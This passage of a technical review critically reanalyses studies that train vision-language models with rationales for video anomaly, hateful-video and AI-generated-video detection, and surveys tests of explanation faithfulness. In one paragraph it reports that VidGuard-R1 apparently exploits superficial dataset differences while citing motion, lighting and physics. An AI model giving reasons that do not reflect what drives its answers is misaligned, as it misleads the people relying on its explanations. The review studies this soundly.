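| Qwen2-VL, untrained | 57.65% | 59.11% | 56.08% |
| Qwen2-VL, label-only | 69.39% | 36.17% | 79.87% |
| Qwen2-VL, RB-FT | 80.61% | 74.67% | 84.30% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 55.10% | 60.36% | 48.24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, label-only | 76.02% | 51.55% | 84.07% |
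| Qwen2.5-VL, RB-FT | 82.65% | 76.06% | 86.40% |

For hateful video, Xu and colleagues used the English part of MultiHateClip, which has three labels:

| Model and training | Accuracy | F1, normal | F1, hateful | F1, offensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL, untrained | 53.25% | 65.33% | 0.00% | 39.37% |
| Qwen2-VL, label-only | 65.68% | 78.81% | 4.76% | 29.63% |
| Qwen2-VL, RB-FT | 68.64% | 81.27% | 14.29% | 42.65% |
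| Qwen2.5-VL, untrained | 54.48% | 66.90% | 2.70% | 40.12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, label-only | 66.86% | 79.92% | 11.11% | 41.35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, RB-FT | 71.00% | 83.47% | 23.53% | 49.78% |

RB-FT has the highest accuracy in all four comparisons. With the newer model, it gains 6.63 points over label-only training on home-camera clips and 4.14 on hateful video. It also beats Gemini-2.5-Pro, a much larger commercial model not trained on the task, on home-camera clips (73.47%) but not on hateful video (75.81%).

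Xu and colleagues don't state the size of either test set, but one can infer the size of the home-camera set from its scores. All six accuracies and all twelve F1 scores correspond to whole numbers of clips in a test set of 196. A set of 392 would also fit, but only if every count of correct answers happened to be even. The scores also imply that 67 to 70 of the 196 clips were normal and 126 to 129 were abnormal. That is about 65% abnormal, compared with 54% in the full dataset, a difference that a random draw would rarely produce.

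With the newer model, label-only training correctly classified 25 normal and 124 abnormal clips, and RB-FT correctly classified 54 and 108. The label-only classifier labeled about 85% of all clips abnormal. RB-FT got 29 more normal clips right but missed 16 more abnormal ones, for a net gain of 13. A homeowner using RB-FT would get far fewer false alarms, but also fewer warnings about real trouble.

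Part of this gain could come from a better threshold rather than better recognition. If the label-only classifier's scores for normal and abnormal clips form two bell curves of equal width, choosing the best threshold would raise its accuracy from 76% to between 79% and 83%, depending on the exact number of normal clips. The top of that range equals RB-FT's accuracy. The same adjustment would leave the older label-only classifier at about 70%, far below RB-FT's 80.61%, so the rationale stage does seem to have improved recognition there. ROC-AUC would show whether recognition improved, but Xu and colleagues don't report it.

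The hateful-video test set probably had 169 videos. Four of the six accuracies correspond exactly to a whole number of videos out of 169, and the other two are within 0.04 points of one. No whole-number counts of videos in a set of that size would give some of the F1 scores, so those scores may contain errors. *Multimodal Hate Detection Using Dual-Stream Graph Neural Networks* (Yue, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full English collection as having 662 normal, 256 offensive and 82 hateful videos. A fifth of that would be 200 videos, but some have probably disappeared from YouTube. *CLARA* (2026), a later paper on hateful video, used only 903 of the 1,000.

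With that mix, a classifier that called every video normal would be right about 66% of the time, which is almost what label-only training achieved. Xu and colleagues emphasise that RB-FT more than doubled the F1 score on the "hateful" class, from 11.11% to 23.53%. But a test set of 169 should contain only about 14 hateful videos. With 14, a classifier would get the first score by flagging four videos as hateful and being right about one, and the second by flagging three and being right about two, so the doubling may come from correctly identifying one more hateful video.

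They also criticise Gemini-2.5-Pro for an F1 of zero on offensive videos, but that score may be mislabelled. The scores for GPT-4o, another commercial model, imply that it correctly identified 28 hateful videos, twice as many as the test set should contain. The "hateful" and "offensive" scores in the table are probably swapped for GPT-4o, and may be for Gemini-2.5-Pro too.

### How certain are the gains?

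Xu and colleagues give no margins of error. The figures in this part are a separate calculation from their percentages, not results they report. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies of label-only training and RB-FT on n test videos, and we treat the two sets of answers as independent samples, the gain divided by its standard error is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n]

Researchers usually want z to be at least 1.96, a value that chance alone would exceed in either direction about 5% of the time.

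| Comparison | Extra videos right | z |
|---|---|---|
| Home cameras, Qwen2.5-VL | 13 of 196 | 1.6 |
| Home cameras, Qwen2-VL | 22 of 196 | 2.6 |
| Hateful video, Qwen2.5-VL | 7 of 169 | 0.8 |
| Hateful video, Qwen2-VL | 5 of 169 | 0.6 |

Only the older model's gain on home-camera clips is larger than its 95% margin of error. The newer model gained 6.6 points on the same clips, but its margin is about 8 points, so the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 14.6.

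Both classifiers answered the same questions, however, so their answers aren't independent, and a paired comparison is usually more sensitive. It uses only the clips on which they disagree. If RB-FT alone is right on b clips and label-only training alone is right on c, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

The paper doesn't give b and c, but the counts for each class set minimums for them. On home-camera clips, the newer RB-FT classifier got 29 more normal clips right and 16 fewer abnormal ones, so b is at least 29 and c is at least 16. That makes z at most 13/√45, or 1.94, still just short of 1.96. For the older model, the paired z is between 2.2 and 2.9. The limits from the hateful-video scores are looser, and z for the newer model could be well above 0.8 if the two classifiers made mostly the same mistakes.

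These calculations are approximate, and small test sets tend to make them look more certain than they are. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated tests of language models and found that with 100 questions, standard 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend other methods for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Sampling error covers only the choice of test clips. Results also vary with the seed, the number that fixes random choices in training such as the order of the examples. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) fine-tuned language models with five seeds on a range of text tasks. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 3.5 to 4.3 points on the three most variable tasks it mentions, but under 0.3 on QQP, the task of matching Quora questions. If accuracy on the home-camera clips varies as much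 as on the most variable task, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about 6 points, nearly as large as the newer model's whole gain.

Two recent papers found even larger differences between seeds. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), accuracy varied by up to 7.7 points across three seeds, more than it did with any change to the data or method. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) adapted vision-language models to new tasks with few examples, and the standard deviation across seeds averaged 28% of the score. Yue and colleagues ran each of their models five times on the hateful videos and averaged the results, but Xu and colleagues don't mention repeated runs.

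The amount of training may also have differed between RB-FT and the label-only classifier. Xu and colleagues ask whether RB-FT wins "under the same training budget", but they give the number of passes only for the two stages of RB-FT. If they trained on all 1,007 clips outside the test set, one pass takes about 63 updates, so RB-FT gets about 126, twice as many as a label-only classifier trained for one pass. With the older model, the label-only classifier seems barely to have learned the task. It scored 69.39%, only about four points more than it would get by calling every clip abnormal. A second pass through the labels might have closed much of the gap, and this is the simplest alternative explanation for the paper's strongest result.

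### Changing the training text

Xu and colleagues also varied the first stage, always on home-camera clips. One experiment added the correct label to each rationale:

| Text in the first stage | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale alone | 80.61% | 82.65% |
| Rationale, then label | 80.61% | 81.65% |
| Label, then rationale | 79.59% | 81.10% |

The RB-FT paper concludes that leaving out the label prevents shortcuts and improves "generalization, calibration, and robustness". The experiment supports little of this. The largest difference is about three clips out of 196, and the paper reports no measure of calibration. More plausibly, the label's position hardly matters here, because RB-FT trains on the labels afterwards anyway.

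The other experiment varied the share of self-generated rationales:

| Share of self-generated rationales | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71.43% | 76.53% |
| 60% | 74.49% | 78.57% |
| 100% | 80.61% | 82.65% |

At 20%, the newer classifier got one more clip right than it did with label-only training. The paper is unclear about what made up the other 80%. It describes the experiment as a comparison with human-written rationales, but attributes the result to the model's descriptions covering the whole training set, which suggests the other clips had no rationale.

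If the other clips had human rationales, the result is striking, because careful human reasons helped very little. Perhaps human text disrupts the model more because it differs from what the model would write. But Zhao and colleagues had Gemini-1.5-pro, a commercial Google model, draft the human rationales in this dataset, and annotators then edited or rewrote the drafts. If the other clips had no rationale, the experiment shows only that more text helped more.

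The scores in this experiment are also inconsistent with each other. With two classes, the two F1 scores determine the accuracy, and in the 20% and 60% rows they give accuracies 0.8 to 2.5 points higher than the printed ones. Either some of the numbers are wrong or some of the model's answers contained neither label.

### Hiding the objects

To find out what the classifiers rely on, Xu and colleagues masked the three most prominent objects in each test clip. As a control, they masked random patches of the same total area instead. They ran this test only on the older model. Masking the objects lowered RB-FT's accuracy from 80.61% to 66.33%, and masking random patches lowered it to 75.51%. The label-only classifier's accuracy fell from 69.39% to 67.86% with the objects masked and to 66.84% with random patches masked. Xu and colleagues take this as strong evidence that RB-FT bases its labels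 on meaningful objects, while the label-only classifier relies on superficial patterns across the frame.

The F1 scores make it possible to recover how many clips of each class the classifiers got right, and these counts complicate that reading:

| Frames | Label-only: normal | Label-only: abnormal | RB-FT: normal | RB-FT: abnormal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 119 | 56 | 102 |
| Random patches masked | 9 | 122 | 41 | 107 |
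| Objects masked | 7 | 126 | 22 | 108 |

If RB-FT called the bear clip abnormal because of the bear, hiding the bear should make it call the clip normal. Across the test set, however, RB-FT correctly flagged six more abnormal clips with the objects hidden than with them visible. Its accuracy fell only because it also called 34 more normal clips abnormal.

RB-FT was trained to detect anything unusual, so it may treat the masks themselves as anomalies. That can't be the full explanation, because random patches made it misclassify only 15 more normal clips. Hiding the main objects probably also removed evidence that a scene was harmless, such as a cat asleep on a sofa. So RB-FT does seem to use the objects, at least to recognise normal scenes. But the test provides no evidence that the dangerous object must be visible for RB-FT to raise an alarm.

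The comparison with label-only training is weaker still. The label-only classifier got only 17 normal clips right before masking, so it had little accuracy to lose. A classifier that calls nearly everything abnormal will look insensitive to masking, no matter what it relies on.

Xu and colleagues also show attention maps for one clip, where RB-FT's attention is concentrated on the main subjects and the label-only model's is scattered. Those subjects are a black bear and a trash can according to the caption, but a bear and a person on the ground according to the text. Even without this discrepancy, one clip would be weak evidence, and Ferreira and colleagues found that attention can match the evidence people marked without the classifier relying more on that evidence.

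### Description or explanation

The model in RB-FT writes its text without knowing the label, and the text need not contain a verdict. This avoids the problem of hindsight, but as a result much of the text describes the clip without giving a reason for any label.

A reason such as "A bear has come right up to the house" leaves out the lighting. RB-FT's prompt requests the lighting, so the description may mention both the bear and the darkness. Such a description doesn't indicate that the bear is the better clue. The security-expert role may still make the text emphasize danger, so the rationales are probably somewhere between a neutral caption and an argument.

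The gain may therefore come from practice at describing this kind of footage, which is close to what Xu and colleagues argue. Ordinary captions could produce the same gain. In *Temporal Gains, Spatial Costs*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL and other models on 20,000 general videos with descriptions and questions, but no rationales for labels. Scores on video tests rose for nearly every model, though scores on still images often fell. Those tests cover general video understanding, not a specialised classification task, so they show only that this explanation for the gain is plausible.

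Xu and colleagues did not train on captions from a neutral prompt, shuffled rationales or any other control text. SmartHome-Bench would allow an unusually direct test, because its annotators wrote a description and a separate justification for every clip. One could train separate versions of the first stage on the descriptions alone, the justifications alone, and justifications taken from other clips with the same label. If the descriptions worked as well as the justifications, reasons would add nothing beyond familiarity with the footage. Each version would need several seeds and a label-only baseline trained for the same number of updates.

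The experiments also don't show that RB-FT gives better explanations, although Xu and colleagues call the resulting model more interpretable. They report no ratings of the rationales from the untrained model or after each stage. The finished classifier outputs only a label, and they don't test whether it can still write a sensible description after the second stage.

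## Other video systems trained with rationales

The rationales in RB-FT mostly describe the footage. Researchers have also trained video systems on text that argues for a label, to recognise hateful or AI-generated videos and to answer questions about films. Accuracy usually rose, but few of these experiments include a version of the same model trained only on labels, and when they do, the two versions usually differ in more than the rationale.

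### Hateful video

The classifier in *CLARA* splits each video into short clips, roughly one per spoken sentence. It combines features of the sound, the frames, the transcript and any on-screen text. It also takes as input a rationale generated by Qwen3-VL-8B, a vision-language model. Qwen3-VL first writes a neutral description of the video using 20 frames, the title and the transcript. It then classifies the video as hateful or not, without access to the correct label, and lists its reasons. The rationale contains the description, the reasons and a sentence giving the verdict and Qwen3-VL's confidence in it.

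To measure what the rationale contributes, the researchers trained the system again without it. They used two datasets of hateful videos, HateMM and DeHate, and the Chinese and English parts of MultiHateClip, with "hateful" and "offensive" merged into one class. Each cell gives accuracy and then macro-F1, in percent:

| Dataset | CLARA without rationale | Full CLARA | Qwen3-VL's verdict alone |
|---|---|---|---|
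| HateMM | 81.5, 80.3 | 87.9, 87.2 | 73.8, 72.7 |
| MultiHateClip, Chinese | 70.8, 64.5 | 77.9, 73.4 | 70.9, 59.7 |
| MultiHateClip, English | 72.7, 71.9 | 76.3, 72.7 | 70.8, 58.8 |
| DeHate | 68.3, 50.6 | 73.5, 65.9 | 65.7, 59.5 |

The rationale raised accuracy by 3.6 to 7.1 points. Without it, accuracy on DeHate was 68.3%, the same as the share of non-hateful videos in the dataset, so a classifier that never flagged anything would have matched it. On the English videos, the rationale raised macro-F1 by only 0.8 points, while the full system's score had a standard deviation of 4.2 points across test splits. Even without the rationale, macro-F1 on those videos was 6.6 points above the best rival system's, so most of the full system's lead came from other parts of its design.

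This comparison measures the value of rationales as an extra input, not as a training target. CLARA is not trained to generate rationales, so Qwen3-VL has to supply one for every new video. Testing rationales as a target would require training the classifier with and without predicting them, then giving both versions the same input at inference.

The rationale also brings in information that the rest of the classifier doesn't have, including Qwen3-VL's verdict and the video's title, which only Qwen3-VL receives. On HateMM, the verdict alone correctly identifies 73.6% of each class on average. If that rate is the same for both classes and the two models' errors are unrelated, a verdict of "hateful" multiplies the odds that a video is hateful by 0.736 / 0.264, or about 2.8. This would raise a 50% probability based on the rest of CLARA to 74%. Accuracy could therefore rise even if the written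 reasons added nothing to the verdict. Removing the description, the verdict and the reasons one at a time would show which of them helped, but the experiment removes them all together.

### Detecting AI-generated video

Several detectors of AI-generated video start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the newer of the two models used for RB-FT, and learn to identify visible defects before classifying a video as real or generated. A defect might be a hand with six fingers or a runner who vanishes from the track.

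*DAVID-XR1* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) collected 416 generated clips and 337 real ones. Annotators marked the type, time and place of each defect and explained why it was a sign that the clip was generated. Gemini 2.5 Pro then expanded these notes into step-by-step reasoning. *Skyra* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) took a similar approach with 25 annotators, who watched each generated video beside a real one with similar content. Gemini's text for the real video describes the corresponding places as free of defects.

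In *VidGuard-R1*, Park, Yang and colleagues (2025) got rationales from a larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, instead of using human notes. They told the model whether each of 30,000 videos was real or generated, and asked it for evidence in the motion, lighting, textures and physics.

The table shows how accuracy changed with each step. The VidGuard-R1 figures are for one video generator, CogVideoX, and the test sets differ between systems.

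| System and step | Before | After | What the step added |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAVID-XR1 | 26.7% (untrained) | 76.7% | Labels, reasoning text, human defect notes and a classification loss |
| VidGuard-R1, first stage | 51.0% (untrained) | 66.2% | Labels and reasoning text |
| VidGuard-R1, second stage | 66.2% | 81.3% | Reinforcement learning on 100,000 more labelled videos |
| VidGuard-R1, quality reward | 81.3% | 84.3% | Information about how far each video's generation had run |
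| Skyra, first stage | 54.0% (label-only) | 90.1% | Reasoning text and human defect notes |
| Skyra, second stage | 90.1% | 91.0% | Reinforcement learning |

Skyra is the only one of these systems with a label-only version of the same model. Skyra scored 36 points higher than that version, but the label-only model had hardly learned anything. It flagged 9.4% of the generated videos, compared with 3.5% before any training, and its accuracy implies that it accepted nearly 99% of the real ones. AIGVDet, a conventional detector trained on the same dataset, reached 69.1%, so the labels contained more information than the label-only model used. That model may have needed different training settings, or only a lower threshold for calling a video generated. ROC-AUC would help distinguish these explanations, but Li and colleagues report only accuracy, recall and F1.

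The Skyra rationales also include the annotators' notes on where and when each defect appears, which the label-only model never received, so the gain reflects the combined effect of the reasoning text and the extra annotation. Training a version on the bare notes (say, "shape distortion, 0.8 to 1.2 seconds", with coordinates) would show whether the prose adds anything. The notes plausibly help a lot, because a defect may occupy a small part of the picture for a fraction of a second, and a one-word label doesn't indicate where or when it appears.

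Reinforcement learning added less than a point to Skyra's accuracy, and without the first stage it failed completely. The model flagged only 0.18% of generated videos, so its answers to any one video nearly always earned similar rewards and gave it little to learn from. The design of the reward mattered more. Li and colleagues penalised the model for calling a real video generated, but not for the opposite mistake. When they treated both mistakes equally, the model called too many videos generated, and accuracy fell to 76.2%.

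DAVID-XR1's 50-point gain overstates its improvement. The test set has only 90 clips, and 75 of them are generated, so a program that called every clip generated would score 83.3%. A fairer measure is the average of the share of generated clips detected and the share of real clips accepted, which rises from 50.7% before training to 75.3% after. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model that received no training on the task, scores about the same (76.0%).

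Gao and colleagues trained no label-only version, so their experiment doesn't show how the explanations affected accuracy. They did vary the weight of the classification loss. This loss comes from a small attached classifier like the one in CLSGen, except that it reads the model's internal state after the rationale instead of before it. They report that adding this loss improved the explanations at every ratio they tried, with substantial gains when it had ten times the weight of the text loss, but they show this only as curves. They also tried reinforcement learning but left it out because the fine-tuned model seldom produced new lines of reasoning.

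VidGuard-R1's second training stage improved it about as much as the first on videos from CogVideoX, and more on videos from HunyuanVideo (18.7 points in the second stage, 10.4 in the first). The second stage uses reinforcement learning to reward correct labels, with a small bonus when a correct response has a suitable length. It also added 100,000 new labelled videos, so the gain can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone. Fine-tuning the same model on all the labels without reasoning would have shown how much of the gain came from the data, but Park and colleagues did not do this.

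For the quality reward, Park and colleagues generated each video at five stages of completion and rewarded the model for estimating the stage as well as for recognising the video as generated. The generators start from noise and remove it in steps, so stopping them early gives a worse video. Accuracy was 81.6% with only finished videos and 85.8% with all five stages. This gain came from more detailed labels and more generated videos, neither of which required human annotation.

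### Scores for the explanations

Gao and colleagues had their own annotators check the explanations. Precision is the share of cited defects that are in the video and are valid signs that it was generated. It was 3.20% for the untrained model, 49.33% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 54.67% for DAVID-XR1, although the paper's text gives 62.5% for DAVID-XR1. The researchers also pooled the valid defects found by all the models and measured the share that each model found. DAVID-XR1 found 29.60%, well below GPT-4.1's 43.11%.

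The paper doesn't state how many explanations the annotators graded, but the scores fit averages over the 75 generated clips. If a clip that the model wrongly called real counts as zero, part of the rise in precision comes from better detection, because the untrained model recognised 11 of those clips and the trained one 58. Over the recognised clips alone, precision would be about 22% before training and 71% after, which would still be a large improvement. Checking defects against the video is a stricter test than asking whether an explanation sounds convincing, but it doesn't show that the defects caused the verdict.

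For VidGuard-R1, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, did most of the grading, on a scale from 1 to 10. The paper doesn't give the number of explanations graded. These are the scores on videos from each generator:

| Model | HunyuanVideo | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| After training on rationales | 6.8 | 6.9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 8.1 | 8.0 |
| With the quality reward | 8.3 | 8.5 |

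The scores rise with accuracy partly because of how the test is designed. The grader receives the correct label and a reference rationale, and is instructed to reward agreement with the reference. A model that gives the wrong verdict will therefore tend to score badly even if it describes the video well. Apart from the general question of how reliable model graders are, a model can also score well by imitating the teacher's rationales.

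Park and colleagues also asked five people to judge explanations for 20 generated videos, all of which VidGuard-R1 had identified correctly. The raters found that the explanation matched the verdict in 89% of cases and gave the explanations an average score of 3.9 out of 5. Low scores mostly went to explanations that cited subtle texture flaws that the raters had trouble seeing. If those flaws were real, some of the low-rated reasons may have been true. In a separate blind ranking of 20 videos, half of them real, five people preferred VidGuard-R1's explanations (average rank 1.67) to those of GPT-4o (2.08) and Qwen2.5-VL-72B (2.22). Neither test included VidGuard-R1 before training, so neither shows how much the training improved its explanations.

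These explanations may also be incomplete. In two public benchmarks, GenVideo and GenVidBench, real and generated videos differ in superficial ways such as length. Park and colleagues write that VidGuard-R1 exceeds 96% accuracy on both by exploiting such differences, yet it was trained to write about motion, lighting, textures and physics. If they are right, the model was using a shortcut, much like the grey tint of night-vision video, while giving other reasons. They built their own dataset to remove these differences, and accuracy on it was about ten points lower.

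Li and colleagues give examples of Skyra's explanations but no scores for them, and they warn that the text may be overconfident or partly invented. They also list the defects named in the explanations of the test videos. Because 82.8% are violations of physics, logic or common sense, they infer that Skyra relies on these more than on the superficial traces of particular generators. But all six specific defects in the list have exactly the same percentages as in the training annotations, including 15.2% for distorted shapes. Such a match is very unlikely because the test set contains many generators absent from training, so the list probably repeats the training figures by mistake. Even a correct list of the defects in Skyra's explanations would not show which ones it uses to classify videos.

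### Questions about films

*Efficient Reasoning Distillation* tested rationales on CinePile, a set of multiple-choice questions about film clips that average 160 seconds. The student model, InternVL2-2B, was trained on 900 questions for which its two most likely answers were closest in probability. InternVL2-4B, from the same model family, received each correct answer and generated a rationale of at most 20 tokens, which the student learned to produce after the answer.

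The researchers then tested the student, without further training, on ActivityNet-QA, a set of questions about web videos. GPT-4o wrote the wrong answer options for this test.

| Training | CinePile | ActivityNet-QA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.34% | 40.20% |
| Label-only, 900 random questions | 31.02% | not reported |
| Label-only, 900 selected questions | 36.34% | 41.46% |
| Label-first, the same selected questions | 38.34% | 43.19% |
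| Unrelated text in place of the rationales | 28.00% | not reported |

The rationales added 2.00 points on CinePile and 1.73 on the transfer test. Choosing the questions well added more, 5.32 points. Unrelated text seriously hurt performance, whereas random words had helped in the experiment with conversation ratings. This fits the idea that such text helps only a student model that would otherwise overfit, and this one may not have overfit with 900 examples and three training passes.

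The researchers also tried rationale-first training, which lowered performance and biased the student towards the last option, E. This agrees with the earlier findings on target order. Giving the student the rationale as an input also helped less than putting it after the answer. The researchers give no accuracy figures for either version, so the size of these effects is unknown.

A larger teacher, with 26 billion parameters, produced a slightly worse student (37.41%). The researchers think its longer rationales overwhelmed the small model. On MLVU, another set of questions about long videos, accuracy rose from 45.0% to 50.5%, close to the teacher's 51.0%, but there is no label-only figure for comparison.

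Some of the paper's other numbers make all of these results less trustworthy. The researchers also tried selecting questions by estimated difficulty. Apart from rounding, every label-only score for that method is halfway between the scores for the other two methods, both on average and in all five question categories. Adding rationales then raises each of its scores by exactly 1.50 points. Separate measurements would almost never produce such regular results, so some of the numbers are probably estimates or errors. The researchers also write that rationales help especially with questions about time, but with the best selection method that category gained the least (1.42 points).

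### Where labels do as well or better

VidGuard-R1 also provides evidence against training on rationales. Park and colleagues trained several conventional video networks on their dataset using only labels. The best reached 78.5% on CogVideoX videos and 79.7% on HunyuanVideo videos, while the rationale-trained model scored 66.2% and 63.2% after its first training stage. On GenVidBench, it scored 66.1%, compared with 79.9% for the best conventional network. On GenVideo, it matched the best earlier detector, with an F1 of 0.90.

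The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model trained with rationales. Its first stage used 30,000 videos and a single pass, and Park and colleagues intended it mainly to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. The conventional networks may have trained on all 130,000 videos. Still, they are much simpler systems, and using a large language model with a written reason for every video did not make up for whatever advantage they had. Some of these networks, such as SlowFast and TimeSformer, come from research on action recognition, but the task here was to spot generated videos, so the result doesn't show whether rationales would help a model name actions.

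In the second stage, Park and colleagues compared two ways of using the additional 100,000 videos. The first, direct preference optimisation, trains the model to prefer one text to another. For a real video, the preferred text was a rationale ending in "real", and the rejected text was the rationale for its generated counterpart, ending in "fake". Accuracy was 79.1% on CogVideoX and 80.9% on HunyuanVideo. The second was reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own reasoning and received rewards based on the labels. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 81.3% and 81.9%. Once the model had learned the format, training on more teacher-written rationales worked no better than training on labels.

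Skyra did much worse on unfamiliar data. On GenVideo, which contains videos from older generators, Li and colleagues report that supervised training lowered accuracy from 68.3% to 64.0%, which they attribute to mild overfitting. The model detected only 28.7% of the generated videos. Rationales about impossible movements and distorted bodies should apply to any generator, so the drop is disappointing. Reinforcement learning on the original data raised accuracy to 71.8%. A further round on 2,200 GenVideo examples, with labels but no new defect notes, raised it to 91.0%. On this test, a small number of GenVideo labels helped more than detailed rationales written for other videos.

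Researchers who look for anomalies in surveillance video have a practical reason to prefer labels, because labelling a whole video takes much less work than writing a reasoned account of each event. *Representation–Behavior Alignment for Explainable Weakly-Supervised Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) notes that specialised detectors trained on such labels already achieve strong accuracy, but that their scores are not connected to any written explanation. According to the paper, training on instructions makes language-based detectors more accurate but requires frame-by-frame annotation or written reasoning. The paper's own method adjusts a small set of added weights using only video-level labels, and it reports accurate detection and consistent explanations. If these results hold up, a detector may not need rationales in its training data even to produce explanations. The paper also points out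 that a language model's internal state often contains more information about a task than its text reveals, which may be why the method works without them.

*Reason or Recite* (2026), on anomalies in traffic video, points out that machine-written rationales carry the style of the model that wrote them, so a student model may learn that style along with the evidence. The paper proposes reorganising the generated reasoning around evidence, which takes far fewer resources than reinforcement learning.

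A fair test would be to train the same model on the same examples with and without the reasons. *Tiny but Trusted* (2026) did this for anomalies in time series, such as sensor readings. It trained one version of its vision-language model to predict only the intervals that contain anomalies, and another to predict the intervals and explain them. Training on the explanations improved both precision and recall. This result may not carry over to video, because much of what distinguishes one video from another is harder to put into words than a spike or a sudden drop.

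## Whether training improves the explanations themselves

Training a classifier to imitate human rationales should make its explanations more plausible, but not necessarily more faithful. Some recent experiments instead train models on explanations derived from their own behaviour. This makes the models' explanations more faithful on some tests, though how much these results mean depends on the test.

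### How researchers test explanations

The most direct way to judge explanations is to ask people. In *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) showed annotators a question, a model's answer and its explanation, and asked whether the explanation justified the answer. Annotators responded on a scale from 1 ("no") to 4 ("yes"), and an average above 2.5 counted as plausible. One question was about Danny, who nearly missed a flight because he stayed too long in an object made for humans to relax in. The correct answer was "bed", but the model chose "couch" and explained that a couch is an object made for humans to relax in. This explanation justifies the answer well, even though the answer is wrong. Ratings like these measure plausibility, and they can miss other faults too. For example, an expert approved the dementia rationales that made students less accurate.

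A cheaper method is to compare the explanation with a human-written one. BERTScore, a common measure, matches the words of the two texts by meaning. This also measures plausibility, but only crudely. "The bear is outside the house" and "The bear is inside the house" would get similar scores, although they contradict each other. A correct explanation that cites different evidence from the human-written one would score lower than either.

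Language models can also grade explanations. Li, Ma and Peng (2024), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had GPT-4 list visual clues for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, such as a robin's beak and tail. Two versions of GPT-4 and four people then rated samples of the lists from 1 to 5, and the models' scores correlated with the people's at 0.82. The researchers therefore had the models grade every list, and 964 categories scored at least 4. The agreement supports using the models to judge plausibility, but the graders are versions of the model that wrote the lists and may share its mistakes. A grader that knows the correct label, like the one for VidGuard-R1's video explanations, will also tend to reward correct labels.

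Testing faithfulness requires an experiment on the classifier. The simplest is to delete the evidence that an explanation cites and see whether the label changes. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka, 2025) gives the example "I hate waking up early", which a model labels negative, citing the word "hate". The explanation passes if the label changes when "hate" is replaced with a blank.

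A model could pass the test by citing every word in the sentence, since deleting all of them would change most labels. Doi and colleagues therefore mostly limited each explanation to one word. The test can also reject a faithful explanation. In "I hate these awful mornings", either "hate" or "awful" may be enough for a negative label, so deleting only one of them would not change the label.

Another experiment checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, used a second language model as the observer. It reads a question, the model's answer and the reasoning, and then predicts the model's answer to a changed version of the question. The value of the reasoning is

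gain = observer's accuracy with the reasoning − observer's accuracy without it

In both cases the observer knows the original answer. Without this subtraction, reasoning could get credit for what the answer alone reveals, a form of the label leakage that Hase and colleagues corrected for in 2020. An observer could also predict the model's answer by solving the changed question, because a good model is usually right. Among their computer-generated questions, Hase and Potts therefore kept only those on which the model and the observer gave different answers.

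This measures faithfulness, but only for the changes tested. Reasoning that mentions the bear may help the observer predict what happens when the bear disappears, but not the effect of the night-vision tint.

Tests of faithfulness can also disagree with each other. Dhaini and colleagues applied two to the same explanations. The first averages three checks, one of which is whether the model detects that important words are missing from the question. The second rewrites the explanation to support another answer and checks whether the model switches to that answer after reading it. The tests disagreed on about half of the explanations. By design, the first test passed only the top quarter. Two unrelated tests would also disagree half the time if the second passed half of the explanations (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.5). The second test may partly measure how easily a rewritten explanation changes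 a model's answer, rather than whether the original explanation was true.

Dhaini and colleagues found that using the highest-scoring explanations as worked examples in a prompt raised average accuracy by about one point over using randomly chosen ones, whichever test they used to score them. But individual results varied widely. On school mathematics, choosing by the second test raised one model's accuracy by 37 points and lowered another's by 41.

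### Agreement between the two target orders

In *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026) proposed a test that needs no deletions or observers. They ask a model the same question twice, once with the rationale first and once with the label first, and count how often the two labels match:

agreement = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[label-first answer to xᵢ = rationale-first answer to xᵢ]

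They argue that if an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, the order should barely matter.

The experiment used two image models with seven billion parameters each, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. Liang and colleagues trained each model on both orders, with the same label and rationale in each:

L = −log p(r then y | x) − log p(y then r | x)

They used three datasets. The first, A-OKVQA, has multiple-choice questions about pictures that require outside knowledge, such as what the number 30 on a cake means. It has about 17,000 training examples with human rationales. The untrained models answered almost perfectly when given these rationales, so the rationales probably often reveal the answer. The second, e-SNLI-VE, asks whether a picture supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither. Qwen2.5-VL was given the labels and wrote 100,000 rationales for this dataset, and the researchers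 kept those that led the model to the correct label. The third, Winoground, requires matching pictures to captions that use the same words in different arrangements, and it supplied only 800 training questions.

The table gives accuracy in percent, except in the e-SNLI-VE rows, which give F1 for the "contradiction" label. Each cell lists the rationale-first score, the label-first score and the agreement between the two orders.

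| Test | Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA, 1,075 easy questions | LLaVA | 76.7, 76.0, 82.2 | 78.8, 78.6, 90.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 86.2, 87.8, 91.5 | 86.5, 88.0, 92.2 |
| A-OKVQA, 70 hard questions | LLaVA | 65.7, 75.7, 74.3 | 73.9, 76.3, 90.0 |
| e-SNLI-VE, contradiction | LLaVA | 62.4, 75.6, 63.5 | 83.5, 86.4, 92.4 |
| | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.2, 52.1, 58.1 | 87.4, 88.4, 93.5 |
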